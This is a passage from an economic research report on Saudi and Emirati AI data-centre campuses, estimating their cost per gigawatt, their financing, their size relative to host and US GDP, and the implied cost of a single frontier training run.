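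MEED Projects gives November 2029 as the completion date, but this is very unlikely to cover all 6 GW, since Humain's target for all of its sites together is 3 GW by 2030. The date may refer to the infrastructure or to an early phase. Al-Saad could eventually become one of the largest AI sites in the world, but for now it has the same weakness as the later phases in Abu Dhabi, because the planned total is very large and the first building is small.

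### Oxagon

Work has gone further at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast that is part of Neom, the kingdom's huge urban development, which has been scaled back. Humain's partner there, the developer DataVolt, will own and operate the site. The companies announced on 31 August 2026 that they had begun building 100 MW, which should be available in 2028. This is part of a planned 360 MW first phase, on a campus that could grow to 1.5 GW (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026); CNA, *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center*).

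These plans are much slower than the original ones. In February 2025, before Humain existed, Neom and DataVolt agreed on a $5 billion investment whose first phase was to have 1.5 GW running by 2028. The full campus is now planned at 1.5 GW, and only a fifteenth of that is under construction for 2028. Cost overruns and weak oil prices, which have led the Saudi government to cut back its plans for Neom, may have contributed to the delay.

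### The plans with xAI and Amazon Web Services

Two American companies have agreed to much larger projects. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a network of Saudi data centres around a main site of at least 500 MW, which would be xAI's first large site outside the United States. This is the Saudi project most clearly connected to training because, according to HUMAIN (2025), the machines would help train future versions of Grok as well as run finished models. The first cluster would have about 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and draw about 50 MW, based on the power per chip in Humain's early plans. In October 2026 EnterpriseAM still listed the 500 MW site among Humain's commitments, but gave no date for construction.

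Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has agreed with Humain to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. The first data centre would have a capacity of 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW, according to the Croatian news site tportal. AWS would install and manage up to 150,000 chips there. At the 2.3 to 3.3 kW per chip in Humain's latest Nvidia plans, 150,000 chips would need roughly 350 to 500 MW. Installing all of them would therefore require an expansion beyond the first 100 MW, which AWS has described only as a possibility.

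### Building contracts and double counting

Humain's largest construction contract to reach the work-order stage is with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. In August 2026 the two companies expanded the project from 50 MW to 250 MW and raised the contract's value to more than 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion). This is about seven times Al Moammar's 2025 revenue (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026, *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*). Al Moammar began issuing work orders in October. For a job this large relative to its revenue, it will probably rely heavily on subcontractors and lenders, which makes delays more likely.

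Humain and Center3 launched a separate programme in December 2025. They aim to start with up to 250 MW and use the early sites as a template for reaching 1 GW. Under the first contract, an Egyptian and an Indian contractor will build a data centre in Riyadh with 16.2 MW of computing load in 16 months, for about $200 million. A later phase would bring it to 50 MW.

Other announcements name a partner but not a site. AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, agreed to develop Saudi projects with an initial investment of about $3 billion (Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal*, 2025). The American cloud company Together AI is to work with Humain on a new 250 MW data centre (Together AI and HUMAIN's *Together AI und HUMAIN gehen eine strategische Partnerschaft ein*).

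These plans add up to more than 10 GW, well above even the 2034 target, so some almost certainly overlap. For example, a partner's data centre may stand on a plot at Al-Saad. The figure of 250 MW also appears in four announcements: the Al Moammar contract, the start of the Center3 programme, the Together AI partnership and a loan framework from January 2026. EnterpriseAM says that the Al Moammar and Center3 projects are distinct, but the other two announcements could refer to the same buildings as either of them.

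The projects with a builder at work or under contract total about 366 MW, made up of Al Moammar's 250 MW, the 100 MW at Oxagon and the 16.2 MW in Riyadh. Oxagon should be ready in 2028 and the Riyadh project, at 16 months from October 2026, in early 2028, so only the Al Moammar project might be complete by the end of 2027. Humain may have other sites under construction that it has publicised less, and in August 2025 Amin said it had secured power for a 100 MW data centre due in 2026. But the 1.7 GW goal looks out of reach if it refers to machines in operation. Amin may be counting capacity that Humain has contracted or started to build.

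### Customers

Humain's first customer at Oxagon is Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands. In October 2026, Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW, half the capacity under construction, in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* says Nebius expects to install Nvidia-based computing equipment there to serve customers around the world. That would fit a model Amin has described, in which Humain supplies a building and the tenant buys the chips.

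At the same time, Humain expanded its plans with Nvidia to 84 MW of computing equipment, or about 27,000 chips. It expected to start installing 14 MW for its own cloud service before the end of 2026. Another 70 MW, using Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would follow from mid-2027. Humain has set aside 50 MW of this for an unnamed American client, starting in June. The Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements, according to The National, and all of these chips need American export approval.

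In November 2025, a year before the 84 MW plan, Humain said it would install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. The 27,000 chips now scheduled are less than 5% of that number.

Amin says Humain has plenty of demand. "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed," he said in September 2026 (Martin 2026, *The 'Switzerland' of AI*). He had made a similar claim in August 2025, when only about 1% of Humain's customers for running AI models came from Saudi Arabia. The claim has some support. In a November 2025 interview carried by LexisNexis, Amin said that Luma AI, which makes video-generating models, had contracted for all of a planned 100 MW data centre. But the Nebius agreement is preliminary, and selling a small amount of capacity is much easier than finding tenants for several gigawatts.

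Some of the demand also comes from companies that Humain has financed. It invested $3 billion in xAI, its planned tenant for 500 MW. Humain is also preparing a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin says will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Contracts with such tenants are weaker evidence of the appeal of Saudi sites than contracts with unconnected companies would be.

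### Ownership and financing

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, and PIF kept 51%. Arab News reports that Aramco is paying about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, so the cash alone doesn't show what Humain is worth. The cash payment is slightly less than Humain invested in xAI. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services in its oil, gas and chemicals operations.

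Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of the company's capital and outsiders 70%. He plans to sign up tenants before building and then borrow against their contracts, because lenders ask who will rent the space and on what terms. If the $2.6 billion from Aramco were the shareholders' 30%, it would support total spending of nearly $9 billion. Amin says a data centre usually costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, so that would pay for about three-quarters of a gigawatt, without chips. Reaching the 1.7 GW goal would take more than twice as much money.

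The first outside lender to sign was the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state body that finances development. In January 2026 it and Humain announced a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 MW of data centres (HUMAIN and Infra, 2026). In November they signed financing agreements for up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), just over half the framework amount. Of this, 1.1 billion riyals will help Humain buy and install chips drawing about 25 MW. The other 1.4 billion will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW of later data centres.

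Humain is preparing a much larger package. It hired Goldman Sachs to advise on raising at least 20 billion riyals ($5.33 billion) for 2 GW of data centres and chips in the Riyadh area, two unnamed sources told Reuters. Humain also wants to set up a domestic data-centre fund with an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, if regulators approve, and a separate fund for chips. Amin hopes to list the company's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. An adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing then would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead.

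Loans from Infra count towards the 70% that Amin wants from outside Humain, but they come from the Saudi state, which also controls both of Humain's shareholders. Humain can therefore depend less on PIF, which has told its companies to draw less on the fund, without much reducing the kingdom's total exposure. Blackstone's $3 billion is the clearest large commitment of foreign money.

### What the sums cover

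The 20 billion riyals that Goldman Sachs is helping to raise for 2 GW come to about $2.7 billion per gigawatt. Infra's chip loan of 1.1 billion riyals (about $293 million) for 25 MW comes to about $12 billion per gigawatt, more than four times as much.

Neither the Goldman Sachs package nor the Infra loan covers the full cost of a gigawatt. The Goldman Sachs figure is the minimum Humain is trying to raise. At Amin's rate, data centres for 2 GW would cost $22 billion to $24 billion without chips, so that minimum would cover less than a quarter of them. The rest would have to come from shareholders, tenants and later loans. The Infra loan excludes the building and its power supply, and may not cover the full price of the chips. Oracle's reported order for the Stargate site in Texas came to about $33 billion per gigawatt for chips alone, nearly three times the Infra loan per gigawatt. Either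 Humain will pay for some of its chips from other sources or it is buying cheaper ones.

| Deal or estimate | Amount | Capacity | Amount per GW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs package | At least $5.33 billion | 2 GW | $2.7 billion | Part of the money for data centres and chips |
| Infra framework, January 2026 | Up to $1.2 billion | 250 MW | $4.8 billion | Non-binding financing terms |
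| Al-Saad campus, as estimated by MEED Projects | $47.9 billion | 6 GW | $8.0 billion | Buildings, power systems and site works |
| Al Moammar contract | $2.34 billion | 250 MW | $9.4 billion | Construction |
| First Al-Saad building, as estimated by MEED | $1 billion | 100 MW | $10 billion | Engineering, equipment and construction |
| Infra chip loan, November 2026 | Up to $293 million | 25 MW | $12 billion | Chips and their installation |
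| Center3 site in Riyadh, first phase | $200 million | 16.2 MW | $12 billion | Construction |
| AMD agreement, May 2025 | Up to $10 billion | 500 MW | $20 billion | Computing capacity over five years |

The construction figures agree fairly well with each other and with Amin's rate. Buildings and their power and cooling equipment seem to cost Humain about $8 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. The AMD agreement is the only one in the table that is well above this range, probably because its $10 billion includes a lot of computing hardware.

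The closest Humain has come to stating a total cost was in May 2025, when Amin told the *Financial Times* that the plan for 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034 would take $77 billion at current market rates. This figure comes from a summary by PYMNTS, which leaves some doubt about which capacity he meant. If he meant 6.6 GW, the cost is $11.7 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly the rate he gave Martin for data centres in September 2026, and the $77 billion would exclude most or all of the chips. If he meant only the 1.9 GW, the cost is about $41 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE with chips included.

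6.6 GW is the more likely reading because it fits Amin's later rate. That rate also explains Martin's figure of a little over $30 billion for the current target of 3 GW. The total is close to the reported price of Stargate UAE, which has a third of the capacity, because Martin's figure covers the data centres but not the machines inside them.

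## Campus costs as a share of host GDP and US GDP

Comparing a campus's cost with a country's GDP requires a full price per gigawatt, covering land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, chips and networking. Most of the Saudi prices leave out the chips, and nobody has published a breakdown of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE is supposed to cost. Estimates of the full price run from about $30 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost between 23% and 36% of the UAE's annual GDP, but less than 0.8% of US GDP.

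### The full cost of a gigawatt

The investment research firm Bernstein estimated in October 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, according to the blog Techflie (2025). About 39% of that, or $13.7 billion, pays for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the AI calculations. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on Bernstein's estimates, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to one-third, or nearly $12 billion. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, the batteries and electronics that bridge short power cuts 4%, and cooling about 4%. The remaining $10 billion or so covers networking, storage, land, the building and the other parts of the servers.

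The factories that make the processors receive only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, according to Bernstein, so much of a GPU's price probably pays for Nvidia's design work and profit. A buyer who accepted another company's chips might therefore pay much less. Humain's agreement with AMD, at up to $20 billion per gigawatt, is consistent with this.

The highest estimate comes from Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers. He expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which Humain plans to install from 2027, to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes $32 billion for up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, and about $15 billion for everything else. Foxconn should know what a rack costs, but the $47 billion is a maximum. At Morgan Stanley's estimate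 of $8 million per rack, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

Epoch AI has modelled a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment at about $8.5 billion a year, from which a rough purchase price can be worked out. In the model, the owner must recover 24% of the price of servers and networking each year, and 13% of the price of the building, to pay for them with a normal return. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year. If the building and its equipment cost $11.5 billion, the middle of Amin's range for Humain, they add another $1.5 billion a year. That leaves at most $6.4 billion a year for servers and networking, which implies a purchase price of about $27 billion. The whole site would then cost no more than about $38 billion, the same rate that Epoch AI seems to have applied to Stargate UAE.

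An older machine, xAI's Colossus, gives a lower figure of about $23 billion per gigawatt for the hardware alone. Colossus was the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

*Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous compilation of industry figures, gives the most detailed cost breakdown for the building and its equipment. It is weak evidence by itself, but its total for a standard large data centre, $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, agrees with Amin's rate.

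| Part of a 1 GW site | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building shell and fit-out | $3.7–5.5 billion | *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* |
| Electrical systems | $4.0–5.4 billion | The same |
| Cooling | $2.0–2.4 billion | The same |
| Extra power and cooling equipment for densely packed AI chips | $2.5–5 billion | The same |
| Servers, chips and networking | $23–32 billion | Colossus and Foxconn's racks |

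Adding up the parts gives $35 billion to $50 billion, so $30 billion is a low but possible price for a gigawatt. Humain's lowest construction estimates are about $8 billion per gigawatt, and hardware at the price of Colossus would bring the total to $31 billion. The building is also easier to make cheaper than the hardware. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) found that specialist AI cloud companies build data centres for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud sites. If that saving applies to the building but not the chips, it would take about $6 billion off a gigawatt, or a sixth of Bernstein's total.

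A fair range for the cost of a gigawatt campus is therefore $30 billion, the reported price of Stargate UAE, to $47 billion, Foxconn's figure. Chips and servers make up most of the cost at both ends of the range, so the generation of chips affects the price more than any feature of the site.

### GDP and the shares

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates 2026 GDP at current prices at about $661 billion for the UAE, $1,343 billion for Saudi Arabia and $32.6 trillion for the United States. One per cent of the US figure is $326 billion. In January, Gilson (2026) gave a slightly lower round number that is widely used, "more than $310 billion". The US column of the table uses $310 billion as the ceiling, which makes it a little easier for a Gulf campus to reach.

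| Campus | Price per GW | Total cost | Share of UAE GDP | Share of Saudi GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $30 billion | $30 billion | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| 1 GW | $47 billion | $47 billion | 7.1% | 3.5% | 0.15% |
| 5 GW | $30 billion | $150 billion | 23% | 11% | 0.48% |
| 5 GW | $47 billion | $235 billion | 36% | 17% | 0.76% |
| 6 GW | $30 billion | $180 billion | 27% | 13% | 0.58% |
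| 6 GW | $47 billion | $282 billion | 43% | 21% | 0.91% |

The UAE's GDP is the least certain of the three. An earlier IMF series in DBnomics' *United Arab Emirates* lists $549 billion for 2025 and $577 billion for 2026, while another IMF estimate for 2026 is $622 billion. Depending on the 2026 figure, the low-priced 5 GW campus costs between 23% and 26% of the UAE's output. For Saudi Arabia, a second IMF estimate of $1.39 trillion would lower the shares only slightly. Uncertainty about GDP therefore affects these shares less than uncertainty about the price of a gigawatt, which differs by more than half between the low and high estimates.

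At the low price, the 6 GW campus planned at Al-Saad would cost the equivalent of 13% of Saudi GDP, compared with 23% of UAE GDP for the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi. The Saudi share is smaller because Saudi Arabia's economy is twice the size of the UAE's.

### How close a campus comes to 1% of US GDP

At $30 billion per gigawatt, the Abu Dhabi campus would cost $150 billion, or just under 0.5% of US GDP. It would reach 1% at $62 billion per gigawatt, about a third more than Foxconn's maximum. Al-Saad, in Saudi Arabia, would reach 1% at about $52 billion per gigawatt, 10% above Foxconn's maximum, if all six plots were built with expensive chips.

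That would not break Cotra's ceiling, which covers only the computation for a single training run.

Much larger sites could appear without Gulf money. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. Each year, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power demand doubled. If both trends continued to June 2030, the leading system would have two million chips, draw 9 GW and cost $200 billion in hardware. Adding $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings brings the total to roughly $300 billion, nearly 1% of present US GDP.

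The power trend has held so far. Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 gives about 900 MW in October 2026, and the New Carlisle site had 1,037 MW that month. On the same trend, the leading site would pass 5 GW during 2029. A 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would be the world's largest only if G42 finished it before then, and G42 has not announced a date for anything beyond the first gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues doubted that the trend could last to 2030, because it would require 9 GW, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected companies to spread training over several locations instead.

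Private companies also account for most of the trend. Their share of the computing power in the data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the United States hosted about three-quarters of the total. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but American companies were clearly leading before the Gulf campuses began.

### Spending per year of construction

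A campus takes years to build, so its yearly cost better measures the strain on an economy. Khazna set a three-year schedule for the whole of Stargate UAE. Spread evenly over that period, $30 billion comes to $10 billion a year, or 1.5% of UAE GDP and 0.03% of US GDP.

Neither full campus has a firm schedule, but five years would be fast for either. Built over five years, the Abu Dhabi campus would cost $30 billion a year at the low price (4.5% of UAE GDP) and $47 billion at the high price (7.1%). Al-Saad would cost $36 billion to $56 billion a year, or 2.7% to 4.2% of Saudi GDP. Building over ten years would halve these annual figures.

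These amounts are not large relative to US GDP. At the low price, the Abu Dhabi campus would cost about 0.1% of US GDP a year, roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

Spreading the cost over the construction period leaves out the cost of replacing hardware. Buildings last for decades, but owners replace AI chips after a few years, so keeping a campus useful means spending most of its budget again. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year includes this replacement cost. For 5 GW it amounts to about $43 billion a year, or 6.4% of UAE GDP, for as long as the campus runs with up-to-date equipment. If the chips lasted only three years, the figure would be about $13 billion per gigawatt, and 5 GW would cost almost 10% of UAE GDP a year. The model uses American prices for electricity, labour and land, but most of the cost is hardware, which would cost a similar amount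 in Abu Dhabi.

### The Manhattan and Apollo shares applied to the hosts

Cotra puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of one year's US GDP and that of Apollo at 3.6%. The same shares of the UAE's GDP would be about $11 billion and $24 billion. Stargate UAE, which is a fifth of the planned campus, would cost more than either at $30 billion.

Yearly figures lead to the same conclusion. Apollo's annual 0.9% of GDP would be $6 billion in the UAE, while Stargate UAE would cost $10 billion a year for three years.

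Saudi Arabia has a larger economy, so the same spending would be a smaller share of its GDP. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would equal about $23 billion there, and Apollo's about $48 billion. One gigawatt at $30 billion would fall between the two, and the first two plots at Al-Saad, at $60 billion, would exceed both.

The cost of Stargate UAE, which is already under way, is a larger share of the UAE's GDP than the Manhattan Project or Apollo was of US GDP, and the full campus's share would be more than six times Apollo's. But the two US programmes may not show the most that a country will devote to an AI campus, because the US government paid for them out of taxes and borrowing, bought mostly from US firms, and sold nothing at the end. A data centre's owner expects rent from tenants, and a foreign company may buy the most expensive parts.

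### Why host GDP is not a budget limit

Foreign companies could pay for most of a Gulf campus. If Emirati companies paid only for buildings and their equipment, at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost them $50 billion to $60 billion, or 8% to 9% of UAE GDP. OpenAI, Oracle or another tenant would have to pay the rest. The burden on the UAE therefore depends more on how the costs are divided than on the price per gigawatt.

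Most of the equipment also comes from abroad, so a campus adds much less to local GDP than it costs. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports. When G42 buys a $4 million rack from an American supplier, investment in the UAE rises by $4 million, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP does not change. Only local work and materials add to GDP. If these are roughly the land, shell and fit-out, they come to $4 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt. The 5 GW campus would then add about 3% to 4% of one year's GDP, spread over the years of construction, while its total cost equals 23% or more of one year's GDP.

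The tighter limit is what a country earns abroad. Its current account is its income from exports and foreign investments minus its payments for imports and to foreign investors. A surplus lets a country import chips without borrowing or selling assets. The IMF expects the UAE's surplus to shrink from 13.3% of GDP in 2025 to 4.8% in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *IMF sees GCC’s non-oil economy shrinking 0.8% this year as war spreads* (2026). The 2026 surplus would be about $32 billion. In October, the World Bank forecast 8.2%, or about $54 billion, as Gulf News' *UAE economy poised for ‘counterattack’ with 9.5% growth forecast in 2027* (2026) reported.

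Building one gigawatt a year would mean importing at least $23 billion of hardware annually, or between two-fifths and nearly three-quarters of the 2026 surplus. The UAE could afford this, but the campus would use up much of the money the country normally invests abroad.

Saudi Arabia runs a current account deficit, which the IMF expects to widen from 2.6% of GDP to 3.5%, or about $47 billion, in 2026. Completing Al-Saad in five years would mean importing roughly $28 billion of hardware a year, another 2% of GDP. The kingdom would have to borrow the money, sell foreign assets or attract investors who brought their own chips. Amin's plan to raise 70% of Humain's capital from outsiders is consistent with this need for financing.

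Revenue from abroad could eventually cover these payments. If foreign tenants paid rent equal to the full yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, 5 GW would bring in about $43 billion a year, more than the IMF's forecast for the UAE's current account surplus in 2026. The UAE would keep all of this only if Emirati companies owned the chips. If the tenants owned them, they would pay rent only for the building and services, a fraction of that sum.

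The IMF expects a much smaller contribution to growth. Jihad Azour, who heads its Middle East and Central Asia department, said continued investment in AI could add about 0.5 percentage points a year to the UAE's growth, the Emirati state news agency WAM reported in *IMF forecasts UAE economic growth of 7.7% in 2027* (2026). Half a per cent of GDP is about $3 billion. After ten years of such growth, annual output would be about 5%, or $33 billion, higher than otherwise. But Azour was describing AI investment in general, including local businesses' use of AI, so only part of the gain would come from data centres.

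### Barakah and Mozambique LNG

The UAE has built one comparable project, the Barakah nuclear power plant in Abu Dhabi, which has four reactors and a capacity of 5.6 GW. In December 2009 it awarded the main contract, worth about $20 billion, to a South Korean group led by the power company KEPCO. UAE GDP that year was $254 billion, according to DBnomics, so the contract equaled 8% of GDP. By 2016 the total cost had risen to about $24 billion, or 6.6% of that year's GDP of $369 billion.

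Abu Dhabi financed Barakah, a project worth 7% or 8% of national GDP, largely by itself. Its government lent about two-thirds of the money, South Korea's export-credit bank lent a much smaller amount, and KEPCO took a minority stake. A gigawatt of data centre would be no larger a commitment, at 4.5% to 7.1% of GDP. The full 5 GW campus would be three to five times as large as Barakah relative to the economy, and nothing in the UAE's record suggests that the state could pay for that alone.

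The reactors took twelve years to build, from the first concrete in 2012 to the start of commercial service at the fourth reactor in 2024. The plant cost about $2 billion a year over that period, never much more than half a per cent of GDP. It should run for about sixty years, and it sells electricity that the country needs whatever happens abroad. A campus would cost several times more each year, need new chips within a few years, and depend on tenants who can leave when their leases end.

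A foreign-financed project can be far larger than Barakah relative to its host's GDP. In 2019 a group of companies, soon led by the French firm TotalEnergies, decided to build Mozambique LNG, a plant in northern Mozambique to liquefy natural gas for export. It was to cost about $20 billion, which is around 90% of Mozambique's GDP even in 2025 (about $22 billion). Mozambique could not have paid for it, but foreign companies, banks and export-credit agencies agreed to provide most of the money because buyers abroad had signed long-term contracts for the gas.

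The project went ahead despite the small size of the economy, but TotalEnergies suspended work in 2021 after insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma, and did not lift the suspension until late 2025. A Gulf campus with foreign tenants would face a similar risk from missiles and drones.

A company that wants Mozambique's offshore gas has to build there, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power in Texas instead of the Gulf. Foreign investors may therefore pull out of a Gulf data centre more readily than a gas field, and a host that relied on them might have to accept lower rents or put in more of its own money. Host GDP does not set a fixed limit on campus size, but the more the cost exceeds what the state can pay, the more the project depends on foreigners continuing to prefer that site.

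### The war, oil prices and the ratio

War and oil prices have changed the host countries' GDP during 2026. In October the IMF forecast that the UAE's economy would shrink by 3.9% in 2026 and Saudi Arabia's by 3.3%, according to The National (2026). The IMF expected them to grow by 7.7% and 7.9% respectively in 2027, assuming that the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, would begin to reopen in March and return to normal by October.

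These are real growth rates, which exclude price changes. The shares in the table use GDP at current prices, which depends on both output and prices. A fall in oil exports reduces GDP and so raises a campus's share of it, while a rise in the oil price increases GDP and lowers the share.

Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, $25 billion of it in oil. If it produces 15% less oil and everything else stays the same, real GDP falls by almost 4%. If the oil price rises by 40% at the same time, the remaining oil sells for nearly $30 billion, and GDP at current prices rises to almost $105 billion. The cost of a $25 billion campus then falls from 25% of GDP to 24%, even though the country produces less.

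Saudi Arabia sent oil through a pipeline to its Red Sea ports, which limited the fall in deliveries, and higher prices more than made up for the lost volume, the IMF (2026) reported in July. The kingdom's real GDP still fell by an estimated 4.8% year on year in the second quarter, according to Deloitte's *MEcon Monthly Report July 2026* (2026). By October the IMF thought that higher prices were not enough to offset lost production and exports for the region's oil exporters as a group, according to EnterpriseAM (2026). Saudi Arabia had done better than most of them because it had another route for its oil.

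The effects should reverse in 2027. The IMF assumes that oil will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027, a fall of 9%, while production recovers. If hostilities continued through June 2027, it would expect oil at $130 a barrel around the turn of the year and production by OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, 22% below its main forecast for 2027. Together, these changes would raise the value of OPEC's output, but a country whose ports were closed would gain nothing from the higher price.

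The UAE may avoid a recession. In November the IMF raised its 2026 forecast from a 3.9% contraction to 0.2% growth, according to UA.News' *IMF forecasts UAE economic growth of 0.2% in 2026*, which cites The National. After a visit that month, IMF staff said that oil, trade, aviation and tourism had begun to recover and forecast 7.3% growth for 2027, as Khaleej Times' *UAE economy to grow 7.3% in 2027 as IMF cites resilience* (2026) reported. In October the World Bank forecast a 1.6% contraction for 2026, between the IMF's two figures, followed by 9.5% growth. The IMF's estimate for 2026 changed by about four percentage points in a month, so the final figure could still be quite different.

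The disagreement hardly affects the size of the campuses relative to GDP. At unchanged prices, a 3.9% contraction would raise the cost of the 5 GW campus from 23% of UAE GDP to about 24%. The oil price has had a larger effect in the past. UAE GDP fell from $315 billion in 2008 to $254 billion in 2009, when oil was much cheaper, and recovered to $300 billion in 2010. Barakah's $20 billion contract was worth 6.3% of GDP in 2008, 7.9% in 2009 and 6.7% in 2010.

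The war has done more harm to the governments' ability to pay. The IMF expects the combined budget deficit of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states, which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, to widen from 0.8% of GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. The UAE is better placed than its neighbours. The World Bank still forecasts that it will run a budget surplus of 4.2% of GDP, or about $28 billion, which is slightly less than the low price for one gigawatt. Azour expects Gulf output in 2030 to remain below its pre-war path, partly because governments will have to spend more on protecting their economies from further shocks. The later phases of both campuses would compete with that spending for money.

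## From the cost of a campus to the cost of one training run

The machines in the $150 billion Abu Dhabi campus would carry out many training runs and serve users for years. A comparison with Cotra's ceiling on the cost of a single run should therefore count only a share of the price, in proportion to how much of the machines' working life the run uses. A 100-day run on the whole campus would then cost about $10 billion, or 0.03% of US GDP.

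### The conversion formula

The calculation is:

run cost = capital cost × (days of the run ÷ days of useful life) × share of the campus used + electricity and staff

Suppose the owner writes off the 5 GW campus over four years (1,461 days), the period Berg and Ho use for chips. A run that uses every machine for 100 days takes up 6.8% of that time and costs $10.3 billion. A run of 183 days costs $18.8 billion, or 0.06% of US GDP.

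Running costs add only about $1.2 billion for 5 GW over 100 days, based on the estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* of $0.9 billion a year for a typical 1 GW site. Researchers' pay is probably smaller. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes median pay of $330,000 a year including shares, so a thousand researchers would cost $330 million a year. Pay has probably risen since, but Cotra's ceiling excludes salaries, which she covers in her ratio of project cost to final-run cost.

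The table leaves out running costs and measures each result against a ceiling of $310 billion.

| Case | Capital cost | Useful life | Length of run | Share used | Cost of run | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full campus | $150 billion | 4 years | 100 days | All | $10.3 billion | 3.3% |
| Shorter life | $150 billion | 3 years | 100 days | All | $13.7 billion | 4.4% |
| Longer life | $150 billion | 5 years | 100 days | All | $8.2 billion | 2.6% |
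| Half-year run | $150 billion | 4 years | 183 days | All | $18.8 billion | 6.1% |
| Nine-month run | $150 billion | 4 years | 274 days | All | $28.1 billion | 9.1% |
| Half the campus | $150 billion | 4 years | 100 days | Half | $5.1 billion | 1.7% |
| Stargate UAE only | $30 billion | 4 years | 100 days | All | $2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| First 200 MW only | $7.6 billion | 4 years | 100 days | All | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
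| High price, short life, long run | $235 billion | 3 years | 274 days | All | $58.8 billion | 19% |

Even with every input pushed towards a high cost, the run stays below a fifth of the ceiling.

Four years is a reasonable life for chips. Anthropic has leased Google-designed chips for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so both sides presumably expect the chips to be worth using for that long. If $35 billion of the campus's cost were spent on buildings that last twenty years, the 100-day run would cost about $8.4 billion. Scaled to 5 GW, Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site gives $11.6 billion for the same 100 days, including electricity and a return for the owner.

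By the same formula, a single 100-day run costing $310 billion would require about $4.5 trillion of equipment, equivalent to thirty Abu Dhabi campuses or almost seven times the UAE's GDP. Replacing a quarter of that equipment each year would cost $1.1 trillion, or 3.5% of US GDP. That is nearly four times Cotra's annual figure for Apollo.

### Amortised cost and purchase price

Cottier and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Stanford University, compared the amortised cost of a model's training hardware with the price of buying all of it before training begins.

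Their amortised method differs slightly from dividing the price by four years. They assume that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. The cost of a run is then approximately:

amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours into chip-years. The product of the last two terms is 0.32, the yearly depreciation rate.

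Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, for example, cost $800 million to buy. Nvidia released the chip it used, the A100, in May 2020, and OpenAI finished training in August 2022. If delivery took 90 days, the chips would have lost about 43% of their value before the run began. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that the run used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, the chips would have lost about 8% of their remaining value during the run, or $38 million. Electricity brings the total to roughly the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

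The purchase price was therefore twenty times the amortised cost. Across the models in the study, the ratio ranged from about ten to a hundred, depending on how long each run lasted and how old the chips were.

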